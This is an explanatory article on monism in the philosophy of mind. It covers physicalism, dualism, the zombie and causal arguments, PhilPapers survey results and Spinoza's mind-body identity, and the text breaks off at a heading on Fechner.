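# Monism, idealism and neutral monism: can mental and physical states come apart?

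## Conscious states, physical states and what "separable" means

Monism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that mind and matter are not two independent kinds of thing. Dualists disagree, and hold that a person's experiences exist in addition to the person's physical make-up. The most familiar form of monism today is physicalism, or materialism, which holds that everything is ultimately physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) traces the idea to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who supposedly taught that everything is atoms and the void, though the word "physicalism" dates only from the 1930s.

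Other monists disagree with physicalists about what is basic. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza treated thought and extension as attributes of a single divine reality. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley held that everything is mental. Early in the twentieth, William James and Bertrand Russell proposed basic elements that are in themselves neither mental nor physical. David Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, recalls that C. D. Broad sorted the options in 1925 and arrived at seventeen.

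These theories use very different vocabularies, so it helps to apply the same example to each. A woman burns her hand and feels pain. Could there have been the same burn, nerves and brain activity without the pain? Could there have been the pain without any body? Someone who answers yes to every question of this sort thinks conscious states and physical states are separable.

### Conscious states and physical states

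A mental state is conscious, in Chalmers's sense, when there is something it is like to be in it. Examples are seeing a vivid green, feeling a sharp pain, regretting something deeply and thinking that one is late. Phenomenal properties are the qualities that characterise what it is like to be in such a state, such as the felt sharpness of a pain. People also use "conscious" for the ability to tell stimuli apart or to report on one's own condition. Chalmers thinks scientists can explain those abilities by finding the mechanisms behind them, and that the hard problem is to explain why any experience accompanies the mechanisms.

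People usually have several experiences at once. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) describe someone who, at one moment, sees a red book and a green tree, hears birds, feels faintly hungry, has a sharp pain in the shoulder and is a little melancholy. That person could have seen the book without hearing the birds. Still, the experiences seem to belong to one encompassing state, which Bayne and Chalmers call the total conscious state. They find it plausible, but not certain, that a person's experiences always form such a whole. Strictly, a conscious state is this total experience at a time, so two moments that differ only in whether the person hears birdsong are different conscious states.

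A physical state is a configuration of matter and fields that the laws of physics allow, such as a kettle coming to the boil or a brain in dreamless sleep. Physicists can write such states down exactly. As Dickson explains in *Phase Space*, in classical mechanics three numbers for position and three for momentum give the complete state of one particle. A system of N particles needs 6N numbers, so each of its possible states is a single point in a space of 6N dimensions. For a gas of a thousand particles, the space has 6,000 dimensions, and the point moves through it as the gas changes. This is an example of a state space, the set of all the states something could be in, with the relations among them. Quantum physicists replace the list of positions and momenta with a vector, but they also use a state space.

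Nobody has a list of numbers that does the same for experience, though people have been trying since at least 1860. In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) start from a set E of all the experiences one subject can have. Each experience has a set of aspects, such as a red colour or a dull ache. The set E becomes a space once it has structure, such as a relation that puts orange closer to red than to green.

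Mathematical structures are easy to define on any set, including the set of conscious states. A topology, for example, is roughly a choice of which subsets count as "open". Any set with at least two members has one topology in which every subset is open and another in which only the empty set and the whole set are. Both satisfy the axioms but they are incompatible, so satisfying the axioms cannot show that experience really has either structure. Kleiner and Ludwig therefore require a structure to correspond to something in the experience itself. Suppose someone sees one shade as closer to a second than to a third. If that felt closeness changes in exactly those variations of the experience that break a given mathematical relation among the shades, then the relation belongs to the experience. This test is demanding, which is a reason to treat the space of conscious states as a much rougher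 description than the physicist's state space.

### Possibility, laws and grounding

The question "Could there have been a burn without the pain?" has more than one meaning because "could" does. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case, even if only under different laws of nature. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, gives the example of a mile-high unicycle. None exists, but God could have made a world with one in it.

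A law of nature is a regularity that is more than a coincidence. No gold sphere is a mile across, but only because nobody has collected that much gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* contrasts this with the fact that no uranium sphere is a mile across. That is not a coincidence, at least for enriched uranium, because a runaway chain reaction would start long before the sphere got that big. Something is nomologically possible (from the Greek *nomos*, law) if it is consistent with the laws of nature. On the usual view, everything nomologically possible is also metaphysically possible, but not the reverse.

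One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, since these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules, but it need not sell for the same price. The "cannot" is weaker if it depends on the laws of nature and stronger if it holds in every metaphysically possible world. For example, a metal's electrical and thermal conductivity vary together because of the Wiedemann–Franz law, and they might have varied independently had that law been different. Nearly everyone, including dualists, accepts that experience supervenes on the physical in at least the weaker sense. They disagree about whether it does so in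 the stronger sense.

Grounding is a stronger relation than supervenience. One fact grounds another when the other holds in virtue of it, and the grounding fact also makes the other necessary. For example, a bowl is brittle in virtue of the ionic bonds between its atoms (*Metaphysical Grounding*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). Supervenience can hold without grounding. Everything is identical to itself, so no two things can differ in self-identity. Self-identity therefore trivially supervenes on being an antique, though nobody thinks that anything is itself because of facts about antiques.

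### Nine cases

P is the set of physical states plus a blank entry, "no body", and C is the set of conscious states plus a blank entry, "no experience". Conscious and physical states are separable if every pairing of an entry from P with an entry from C is metaphysically possible. There are too many pairings to go through, but three entries from each set are enough to show most of the disagreements.

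| | No experience | Pain | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No body** | nothing there at all | a bodiless mind in pain | a bodiless mind at ease |
| **Injured body** | a zombie | the ordinary case | inverted experience |
| **Resting body** | a zombie | inverted experience | the ordinary case |

The injured body is the complete physical state of the woman with the burnt hand, who is awake and whose nerves and brain are reacting in the usual way. She must be awake and reacting normally because everybody agrees that a burn under anaesthetic can be painless. The resting body is the complete physical state of the same woman an hour earlier, when she was sitting in a chair, awake and unhurt. "Pain" and "calm" each cover many total conscious states. Harald Atmanspacher (2024), in *Psychophysical neutrality and its descendants*, describes this kind of coarse-graining as a partition of a state space,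 which groups all the points that a given measure does not distinguish.

A zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience. The zombie in the injured row winces, runs her hand under the tap and complains that it hurts, exactly as the real woman does, but there is nothing it is like to be her. In a case of inverted experience, the physical duplicate has experiences that differ from the original's. In the usual example, the duplicate's experience of green is like our experience of red. The inverted cases in the grid are more extreme, since a woman who feels perfectly calm is crying out and clutching her hand. A bodiless mind is a subject of experience with no physical state, such as a ghost or a soul as Descartes conceived it.

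Three questions bring out what a theory implies:

1. Which cells are metaphysically possible?
2. Does every physically possible state come with some conscious state?
3. Does every possible conscious state have some physically possible state that goes with it?

Anyone who rules out even one cell of the grid denies that conscious and physical states are separable. Allowing all nine doesn't quite prove that they are, since pain in general might be able to occur in a resting body even if some particular total experience could not. The other two questions go beyond the grid, to physical things such as stones and gas clouds and to experiences that no human being has had. The answer to the last question also depends on which experiences count as possible. Kleiner and Ludwig suggest taking E to be the experiences that the laws of nature allow a subject to have, and the metaphysically possible ones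 may go well beyond that.

### Dualism and physicalism on the grid

Dualists about consciousness hold that physical truths do not ground all the truths about experience. Property dualists hold that people are physical things with some non-physical properties, and substance dualists add that the thing that has those properties is also non-physical. Both usually hold that all nine cells are possible. In the actual world, pain goes with burns because of psychophysical laws, which link physical states to experiences much as other laws link one physical quantity to another. If those laws had been different, the same burn might have gone with calm, or with no experience.

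Dualists can therefore leave the other two questions to the laws. The laws might give experience only to brain states, or they might attach some faint experience to every physical state, even a stone's. They might or might not provide a physical partner for every possible experience. A minority, the necessitation dualists, hold that physical states necessitate experiences even though the two are distinct, which rules out zombies. Their critics cite David Hume's controversial principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things.

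Physicalists hold that physical truths ground all the truths about consciousness. The philosopher David Lewis compared the world to a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and placing the dots settles whether it is symmetrical. If experience is like the symmetry, then an injured body with nothing added occupies exactly one cell, the one with pain, and a resting body occupies the one with calm. On this view, zombies and inverted experience are impossible, so dualists who think they can show that zombies are possible use them to argue against physicalism.

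Most physicalists would say that a stone's states come with no experience. Physicalism requires only that the physical facts settle whether they do, so two physically identical stones in physically identical worlds, with nothing added to either, cannot differ in experience. It also allows physically very different creatures to share an experience, so many physical states can correspond to one conscious state. On this view, every experience that actually occurs has a physical ground. Whether every *possible* experience has one depends on what physicalists say about the top row of the grid.

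Many physicalists allow that bodiless minds exist in other possible worlds. Physicalism is a claim about our world, and it need not imply that ghosts are impossible, just as saying that a house is all brick does not imply that timber is impossible. On the simplest definition, physicalism requires that any two physically alike worlds be alike in every respect. This accidentally rules out a world that is physically like ours but also contains a ghost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* illustrates the problem with "epiphenomenal ectoplasm", a stretch of pure experience that interacts with nothing. It seems wrong that the truth of physicalism in our world should make such stuff impossible everywhere.

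The philosopher Frank Jackson's repair was to limit the claim to minimal physical duplicates. A world that copies all the physical facts of ours, and adds nothing those facts do not require, must be like ours in every respect. A world with a ghost in it contains something extra, so it is not a counterexample. The injured woman in that world is still in pain, whatever the ghost feels. This version of physicalism leaves five cells open, the two ordinary ones and the whole top row. Type physicalists have to be stricter because they identify the property of being in pain with a physical property, so nothing without a body could have it.

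The grid reveals a gap in Jackson's definition of physicalism. Suppose zombies are impossible but the injured body could have had either pain or calm. Then every physical copy of our world must contain some experience, but no particular one. Since each copy contains an experience it could have lacked, no copy is minimal, and the claim that all minimal duplicates are just like our world is vacuously true because there are none. Physicalism would then count as true even though physical facts did not fix what anyone feels. *A note on the definition of physicalism* proposes adding the requirement that a minimal duplicate exist, so that physicalism again rules out inverted experience.

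Philosophers disagree about the qualification "with nothing added", because it leaves open whether physicalism allows additions that prevent consciousness. For example, an angel's spell might leave every physical fact in place but stop everyone from feeling pain. Stephan Leuenberger has argued that physicalists can accept that such "blockers" are possible, and that people who think they are imagining zombies are really imagining blockers. John Hawthorne and Daniel Stoljar disagree. *A note on the definition of physicalism* also rejects this view, and its revised definition excludes both blockers and inverted experience. If Leuenberger is right, physicalism could be true in our world even though an injured body could go without pain in some other world.

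### The monist theories

The remaining theories start from a different account of what is basic. Neutral monists hold that mind and matter are both made of elements that are themselves neither mental nor physical, and that the arrangement of these elements determines whether they make up something mental or something physical. Dual-aspect monists hold that the mental and the physical are two aspects of one underlying reality and that neither can be reduced to the other. Some of them, including Atmanspacher, describe that reality using states that do not factorise into a mental part and a physical part. Russellian monists hold that physics captures only the roles that properties such as mass play, and that the properties filling those roles, called quiddities, also constitute consciousness or help to constitute it. Chalmers's *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* defines idealism as the view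 that mental facts ground all concrete facts, which would include the facts about burnt hands.

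## The two arguments that lead philosophers to monism

Philosophers who adopt these theories are usually dissatisfied with both physicalism and dualism. The best-known argument against physicalism starts from the idea of zombies, and the best-known one against dualism starts from the observation that pain makes people pull their hands away from hot things. In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers finds force in both arguments and uses the conflict between them to argue for a third kind of view.

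### The conceivability argument

Let M be the full list of microphysical truths about our world, meaning everything a completed physics would state about its fundamental entities. Let Q be any truth about experience, such as that the woman with the burnt hand is in pain. The argument runs:

1. It is conceivable that M is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
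3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.

Therefore, physicalism is false.

Something is "conceivable" here if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. This is a stricter test than being able to picture it. A schoolchild may think there is a largest prime number, but Euclid proved that the idea is contradictory, so a largest prime is not conceivable. Philosophers often say "ideally conceivable" to make clear that they mean what perfect reasoning could not rule out.

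The zombie case is the reason for thinking that M without Q passes this test. Someone could list every particle in the woman's hand and brain and add that she feels nothing, without any obvious contradiction. The physicist Adrian Kent (2026) similarly writes in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that it is an objective fact that he has experiences, but that this fact does not follow from quantum theory or general relativity.

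The third premise follows from what grounding is, because if physical facts grounded the pain, no physical copy of our world could lack it. Q can be any truth about experience, so the same reasoning applies to a copy who is physically identical to the woman but feels calm. It does not apply to bodiless minds, which many physicalists already accept as possible.

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument is closely related. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red, so some facts seem not to be physical.

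### How words pick things out

There is a well-known objection to inferring that something is possible because it is conceivable. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, so we cannot rule out by reasoning alone that it is something else. Yet Saul Kripke argued that water could not have been anything else. If he is right, "water is not H2O" is conceivable but impossible.

Chalmers's repair, which he worked out at length in 2009, separates how we use a word to pick something out from the thing we pick out. We pick out water as, roughly, the clear drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers, and the thing we pick out is H2O. Now imagine a world where the lakes contain some other compound, XYZ. If that world turned out to be the actual one, "water is not H2O" would be true, because the stuff in the lakes would be XYZ. If we instead treat it as an alternative to the actual world, the sentence is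 false, because our word "water" names H2O and XYZ only resembles it. Philosophers call this approach two-dimensional semantics because it evaluates one sentence at one world in two ways.

According to Chalmers's revised principle, whatever is ideally conceivable is true in some possible world when we treat that world as actual. Water is no longer a counterexample, because "water is not H2O" is true in the XYZ world treated as actual.

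For the zombie argument to refute physicalism, the zombie world must also be a physical copy of ours when we treat it as an alternative to the actual world. The word "pain" causes no trouble here because, as Kripke pointed out, anything that feels like pain is pain. Physical words are harder because physicists characterise a property such as mass by what it does, including resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. If mass is nothing more than this role, the zombie world contains mass, and physicalism is false. But "mass" may name whichever property plays the role in our world, and a different property might play it in the zombie world, much as XYZ might fill the lakes instead of H2O.

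The conclusion is therefore that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true, meaning that the properties that fill the physical roles (the quiddities) help to make up experience. Chalmers adds that when people imagine zombies, they keep the physical structure fixed but don't try to keep the fillers fixed, since nobody knows what the fillers are. So even if imagining a zombie shows that a structural copy of the woman could lack pain, it gives little reason to think that a copy with the same fillers could.

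### The causal argument

The case against dualism has three main premises:

1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Physical effects do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.

Therefore, experiences are not something extra to the physical.

The woman's pain makes her pull her hand away. But signals also travel from her skin to her spinal cord and brain, and other signals travel to her arm and make the muscles contract. If those physical events are enough to move the arm, a separate, non-physical pain seems unnecessary. The pain could still be a second sufficient cause, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him. That happens occasionally, but it would be very strange if it happened every time pain made someone move.

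Two causes do not compete if one of them makes up the other. When one billiard ball moves a second, the particles in the first ball move it too, but we don't think the second ball is moved twice. So if physical events make up the pain, the pain and those events can both move the arm. Physicalists who identify pain with a brain state have an even simpler answer, since on their view there is only one cause.

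Dualists can reject the premise that experiences have physical effects. Epiphenomenalists do this, and regard experience as a by-product. The drawback is that when the woman says "it hurts", her pain plays no part in her saying so. Kent revives William James's objection that experience looks finely tuned to reinforce useful behaviour, which would be odd if it had no physical effects.

Interactionists instead reject the second premise, causal closure, and say that experience makes a difference that physicists have yet to detect. Chalmers describes this as a large bet on the future of physics. Quantum randomness alone does not show that interactionists are right, because physicalists can reword closure to say that physical causes fix the chances of each event. Experience would then have to shift those chances. Kent mentions a serious proposal, motivated by James's objection, to look for deviations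 from quantum theory on a quantum computer. He thinks experiments will one day reveal a deeper physics than quantum theory, but he concedes that every position on consciousness has difficulties, including his own.

### Accepting both arguments

At face value, the two arguments contradict each other, since one concludes that experience is something beyond the physical and the other that it is not. Chalmers presents physicalism as the thesis, dualism as the antithesis and his own proposal as the synthesis. He calls this a Hegelian argument, though he notes that the pattern apparently comes from Fichte and that Hegel thought it simplistic.

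The synthesis depends on an ambiguity in "physical". Narrowly physical properties are the roles that physicists describe, such as the mass role. Broadly physical properties are those roles plus whatever fills them. The conceivability argument counts against narrow physicalism, because the zombies we imagine share only our structure. The causal argument supports broad physicalism, because a complete cause of any physical event includes whatever fills the mass and charge roles. Both conclusions can be true together if experience is grounded in the broadly physical facts but not in the narrowly physical facts alone.

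Chalmers uses this combination as his definition of Russellian monism, and thinks that whether to call it physicalism is mostly a verbal question. Many panpsychists cannot use the argument, because the problem of too many causes returns if particles have experiences that play no physical role, or if human experience is something extra to the experiences of particles. Neutral monists and some idealists are better placed to use it if they treat what is basic as underlying physical structure.

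The full argument needs three premises about conceivability and three about causation. Someone who is 85% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 38% sure that all six are true. The argument also assumes that something fills the physical roles, which some philosophers of physics deny. Chalmers himself is not confident that panpsychism is true or that it is false.

### How physicalists reply

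Many physicalists, whom Chalmers calls type-B materialists, accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They need to explain why ideal reasoning doesn't rule out zombies if zombies are impossible, and their usual explanation involves the concepts people use to think about their own experiences.

Suppose pain is a certain pattern of brain activity. A neuroscientist can think of it as certain cells firing. Someone who has felt it can also think of it as *this feeling*, using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept, which people acquire by having the experience and can apply without knowing any neuroscience. The two concepts work so differently that nobody can reason from one to the other, even though they pick out the same thing. This gap between the concepts would lead people to find zombies conceivable even if zombies were impossible.

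Chalmers objects that this requires a brute necessity found nowhere else. Type-B physicalists often answer that identities need no further explanation. For example, once astronomers found that the morning star is the evening star, nobody needed to explain why the two always have the same mass.

Philip Goff, in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, distinguishes transparent concepts from opaque ones. The concept of a sphere is transparent, since anyone who has it can work out what it is to be a sphere. The concept of water is opaque, since having it does not reveal that water is H2O. Russellian monists and type-B physicalists can both say that pain is a brain state and that this was discovered by observation. They disagree about which concept made observation necessary. Russellian monists say it was the scientific concept, which covers only what the brain state does. Type-B physicalists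 typically have to say that the concept of pain is opaque too, so that someone in agony does not thereby know what pain is.

Goff finds this hard to believe. He also doubts that the alternative, on which both concepts reveal the whole nature of pain in completely different ways, makes sense. But physicalists can reasonably ask why feeling a state should reveal its whole nature. The case for monism depends heavily on that assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

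Chalmers has also raised a dilemma about phenomenal concepts. If a zombie could lack these concepts, then physical facts do not fully explain them, and the original gap remains, now between physical facts and the concepts. If a zombie would have them too, they seem unable to explain how people know about experiences that zombies do not have. Some physicalists accept that a zombie would have the concepts, and say that its knowledge of its own inner states would parallel ours.

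Illusionists make a more radical reply. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) attributes to Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish the view that phenomenal consciousness is a cognitive illusion. On this view, the woman has a brain state that detects damage, draws her attention and makes her pull her hand away. Her brain also misrepresents that state as having a private felt quality. No such quality exists, so Q is false in the actual world. A physical copy of our world without phenomenal properties is then a world like ours, and its possibility doesn't threaten physicalism. In the grid, the injured woman belongs in the "no experience" column as philosophers define it, although she still suffers in whatever sense illusionists allow.

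The usual objection is that seeming to hurt is the same as hurting. Illusionists answer that "seem" need only mean that the person judges and reacts as if the painful quality were there. As *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* notes, critics including Galen Strawson and Chalmers say that illusionists must still explain why some neural structures produce the illusion and others do not. This is a serious gap, but the question is about judgements and behaviour, which scientists know how to investigate.

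If either reply works, the conceivability argument no longer refutes narrow physicalism. The causal argument still stands, but ordinary physicalism is consistent with it. Monists would still have Bertrand Russell's observation that physicists describe what matter does and leave out what it is. This gives monism only partial support, because, as Goff points out, the physicalists David Lewis and David Armstrong also accepted underlying natures that physics does not reveal, yet analysed conscious states by their causal roles.

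### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, has run two large surveys of philosophers. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports the 2009 survey, in which 931 of 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments responded. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the 2020 survey, in which 1,785 of 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments responded. The percentages below combine people who accept a view with people who lean towards it.

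| | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5% | 57.4% | 51.9% |
| Non-physicalism about the mind | 27.1% | 25.8% | 32.1% |
| Idealism about the external world | 4.3% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Zombies are inconceivable | 16.0% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| Zombies are conceivable but impossible | 35.6% | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Zombies are possible | 23.3% | 19.9% | 24.4% |

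The first two columns give the fairest comparison over time, and they differ little. The last column covers a broader group, leaves out people who skipped a question and counts those who chose several answers, so it does not show that idealism has grown. Chalmers recalls hearing as a graduate student that people start as materialists, then become dualists, then panpsychists, and finally idealists. The data show little sign of this. Among people who responded in both years, idealism rose from 2.7% to 4.2%, which is a handful of philosophers, and physicalism fell from 61.1% to 59.3%.

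In 2020, about 61% of those who answered the zombie question thought zombies were at least conceivable. Three in five of them thought zombies were impossible, so most people who reject the argument reject the step from conceivability to possibility. In 2009, specialists in philosophy of mind were somewhat less likely than other respondents to think zombies possible.

The 2020 survey also included a more specific question about consciousness, which 1,020 people answered. Functionalism, which defines conscious states by what they do, got 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, the identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, and eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism, 4.5%. The 2009 survey did not offer panpsychism, so support for it can't be compared between the two surveys. On a separate question, 62.4% said there is a hard problem of consciousness.

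The panpsychism figure may be less reliable than it looks. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, only 2.0% of the 1,092 people who answered a question about other minds said some particles are conscious, and 89.1% rejected or leaned against the idea. Panpsychists in Chalmers's sense believe some fundamental physical things have experiences, so one would expect the two figures to be closer. The two groups of respondents overlapped only partly, but some of those who chose panpsychism probably meant something looser.

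The questions' wording makes it impossible to count other monists. The idealism question offered idealism, scepticism or non-sceptical realism about the external world. Someone who believes that physical objects exist independently of our observations and have a mental nature could reasonably choose either idealism or realism. Chalmers, who helped write the question, admits this fault but doubts that better wording would have raised the figure for idealism much. Neither survey gave neutral monists, dual-aspect monists or Russellian monists an option of their own. Russellian monists could have called themselves physicalists or non-physicalists, depending on whether they count the fillers as physical. By contrast, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of theories of consciousness, lists fourteen metaphysical positions, with neutral and dual-aspect monism sharing an entry.

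*The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, published by Forstmann and Burgmer in December 2025, measured public belief in a wider range of positions, eight in all, across four studies with 1,074 participants. People most strongly endorsed interactionism, non-reductive physicalism and mystical monism, the view that mind and matter express a single consciousness beyond any individual. Idealism got the least support. The scale includes neutral monism, but defines it as the view that mind and body are two aspects of one neutral stuff, which combines neutral monism with dual-aspect monism.

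## One thing under two descriptions: Spinoza, Fechner and Davidson

Someone who finds both arguments strong could say that the woman's pain and her brain activity are one thing described in two ways. The most fully developed theory of this kind is in Spinoza's *Ethics*, which his friends published in 1677, the year he died. He wrote it like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions.

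### One substance

Spinoza defines a substance as something that exists in itself and that we can conceive without conceiving anything else. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as making up a substance's essence. A mode is a modification of a substance. It exists in that substance, and we can only conceive it through that substance.

Spinoza argues that there is only one substance, which he calls God and identifies with nature. Two substances could not share an attribute, because nothing would distinguish them. God has every attribute and exists necessarily, so any other substance would have to share an attribute with God. Everything else, including stones and people, is therefore a mode of God. James Van Cleve, in *Two Problems in Spinoza's Theory of Mind*, compares modes to waves, which exist because the ocean is moving in a certain way.

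For Spinoza, thought and extension (roughly, taking up space) are two of God's attributes. According to proposition 10 of Part 1, we must conceive each attribute through itself, so nothing about thought explains anything about extension, or the reverse. Descartes also held that we can conceive thought and extension separately, and concluded that minds and bodies are different substances. Spinoza thinks this does not follow, and that one substance can have both attributes.

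Van Cleve points out that "conceiving A without B" is ambiguous. It can mean thinking about A without thinking about B, or conceiving of a situation that contains A and lacks B. Antoine Arnauld pressed this point against Descartes. A student can see that a triangle has a right angle without knowing Pythagoras's theorem, but this does not show that a right-angled triangle could violate the theorem. The zombie argument needs the second sense. If Spinoza meant only that we can describe bodies without mentioning minds, he gave that argument no support. Van Cleve finds both senses in the *Ethics* and cannot determine which one Spinoza intended.

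### Why minds and bodies match

Proposition 7 of Part 2 states that ideas have the same order and connections as things. Spinoza's one-line proof relies on his axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause.

Suppose a hot pan damages the woman's skin, the damage sets off signals in her nerves, and the signals produce a certain brain state. There is an idea of each. By the axiom, the idea of the brain state depends on the idea of the signals, which depends on the idea of the damage, and so on. The ideas are therefore connected in the same order as the physical events. Martin Lin, in his review of Yitzhak Melamed's book on Spinoza, gives a similar example of a stabbing, in which the pain is the idea of the resulting brain state.

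Lin notes that most commentators think the axiom does not fully establish Spinoza's proposition. Spinoza's note to the proposition may help to complete the argument. He says there that a circle in nature and God's idea of that circle are one thing expressed in two ways, and that the same is true of every body and its idea. The main alternatives to this identity, according to Van Cleve, are that God coordinates minds and bodies or that causal laws connect them. If each mind is a body, the correspondence between them needs no further explanation.

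Spinoza also denies, in proposition 2 of Part 3, that the body can make the mind think or that the mind can make the body move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Theory of Attributes* gives the example of moving one's hand, where other bodies and their motions explain the movement, and other desires and ideas explain the desire to move it. So there are two complete explanations of why the woman let go of the pan, one mentioning only nerves and muscles and the other only her pain and her wish to be rid of it. Spinoza replied to readers who doubted that a body could do so much by itself that nobody had yet found the limits of what bodies can do, and that sleepwalkers do things they would not dare do awake.

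Spinoza therefore accepts causal closure and adds a matching principle for the mind. But if the pain is the brain state, and the brain state moves the arm, then surely the pain moves the arm. John Morrison (2022), in *Spinoza on Mind, Body, and Numerical Identity*, raises the related puzzle of how Peter's mind and body can be identical if only the body moves and only the mind thinks.

Karolina Hübner's *Representation and Mind-Body Identity in Spinoza's Philosophy* (2022) describes the most influential answer, which Michael Della Rocca has defended. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although they are the same planet, because what people believe depends on how they think of a thing. On Della Rocca's reading, the truth of a causal claim also depends on how the events are described. "The brain state moved her arm" is true and "the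 pain moved her arm" is false, although the brain state and the pain are the same event. This would remove the contradiction, but beliefs depend on descriptions because they belong to people who describe things, and it is hard to see why causation between events should depend on descriptions too.

Hübner instead reads Spinoza as saying that the woman's mind is her body, existing as something thought about. Descartes had similarly said that the idea of the sun is the sun itself, existing in the intellect as objects of thought do. On Hübner's reading, the body exists in two ways, and there is no reason to expect it to have the same effects in both. This fits Spinoza's claim that the human mind is the idea of the human body, but it depends on a theory of representation that a modern reader may well reject.

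### Minds everywhere

In Part 2 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza also claims that all individual things are animated, though in different degrees. A human mind is God's idea of a human body. God has an idea of everything, so everything has a mind in the same sense. A mind can perceive more if its body can act, or be acted on, in more ways at once. A stone can do very little, so its mind is very limited.

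Van Cleve mentions Jonathan Bennett's suggestion of another reason Spinoza might have had. If bodies above some level of complexity had minds and simpler ones did not, nothing would explain why the line fell at that level, and Spinoza thought everything has an explanation.

Spinoza also holds that nothing can happen in a person's body without the mind perceiving it, which would include everything that happens in the spleen. He tries to soften this by saying that our knowledge of our own bodies is very confused. However, an idea in Spinoza's sense may not be a conscious state. He argues that there is an idea of each stone, but this does not show that stones are conscious.

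### Spinoza on the grid

Spinoza's official answer to the grid comes from Propositions 29 and 33 of Part 1 of the *Ethics*, which state that nothing is contingent and that God could not have produced things in any other way. Only what actually happens is possible, so zombies are impossible, but so is everything else that never happens, such as a mile-high unicycle. It is more informative to set this doctrine aside and ask what follows from the rest of his theory.

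| | No experience | Pain | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No body** | impossible, since the one substance must exist | impossible, since a human mind is the idea of a body | impossible, for the same reason |
| **Injured body** | impossible, since every body has an idea | the ordinary case | impossible, since this body has a different idea |
| **Resting body** | impossible, since every body has an idea | impossible, since this body has a different idea | the ordinary case |

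The exclusions follow from identity because, as Van Cleve explains, if a mind and a body are the same thing, neither could exist without the other. On his formulation, every mental state has a physical correlate and every physical state has a mental one. This is stricter than ordinary physicalism because it seems to rule out two physically different creatures having exactly the same experience. Spinoza would answer yes to the other two questions about the grid, as long as every idea counts as a conscious state.

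Spinoza's theory is much weaker at explaining which experience goes with which body. Proposition 7 matches the causal order of ideas to the causal order of things. If two feelings could swap places without changing that order, the proposition alone would not settle which of them belonged to the burn. The identity of the pain with the burn would settle it, but describing the burn still would not explain the pain, because Spinoza does not allow explanations that cross from one attribute to another.

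### Does thought reach further than extension?

Spinoza thought God had infinitely many attributes, of which human beings know only thought and extension. In 1675, Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus questioned him about this in letters. Melamed (2011) reconstructs the exchange in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Thought*.

Suppose X is one of the unknown attributes. The woman's body is then identical with some mode of X, just as it is identical with her mind. Tschirnhaus asked why her mind perceives the body but not the mode of X. Spinoza replied that each thing has infinitely many ideas in God's intellect, unconnected with one another. He said these ideas make up infinitely many minds, and hers is the one that is the idea of her body.

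This led Tschirnhaus to a more serious objection. If there is an idea for her body, another for the mode of X and so on for every attribute, then thought contains infinitely many ideas for each body. Thought would contain far more than extension, and the one-to-one match would fail. Spinoza needs each body to be identical with its idea, and one body cannot be identical with many separate ideas. So it does not help that infinite collections can be the same size even when one seems larger, as with the whole numbers and the even numbers. Spinoza never answered this objection. He replied only to an earlier one, which was probably based on a faulty copy of the *Ethics*, by correcting the mistake.

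Melamed's solution begins by separating two doctrines that readers had treated as one. The first is that ideas match things, and each idea represents the thing it matches. The second is that the modes of all the attributes match one another, and matching modes are the same thing. Her body and the matching mode of X are therefore the same thing, but neither represents the other. Melamed proposes that each idea has infinitely many facets, one for each attribute. One facet represents her body and is her mind, and another represents the mode of X. Thought has exactly as many ideas as extension has bodies, but ideas have a richer internal structure.

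Lin objects that these facets fit none of Spinoza's categories. They are not substances or attributes, because we cannot conceive them through themselves. If they were modes, there would again be too many modes of thought. Lin also doubts that Spinoza meant to state two separate doctrines, since nobody before Melamed had read him that way. Lin still calls the facets the best solution he knows of.

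Lin thinks the real weakness is the belief in infinitely many attributes, which Spinoza supports with the principle that a thing with more reality has more attributes. If a modern follower kept only thought and extension, most of Tschirnhaus's problem would disappear, but some would remain because Spinoza also believed in ideas of ideas, which have to match something too.

Some philosophers call Spinoza a neutral monist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* instead classifies him as a double-aspect theorist, because his substance is both thinking and extended, whereas a neutral element is neither. Atmanspacher treats him as the first modern Western dual-aspect thinker, in a tradition that later included the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the psychologist Carl Jung.

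### Fechner's inside and outside

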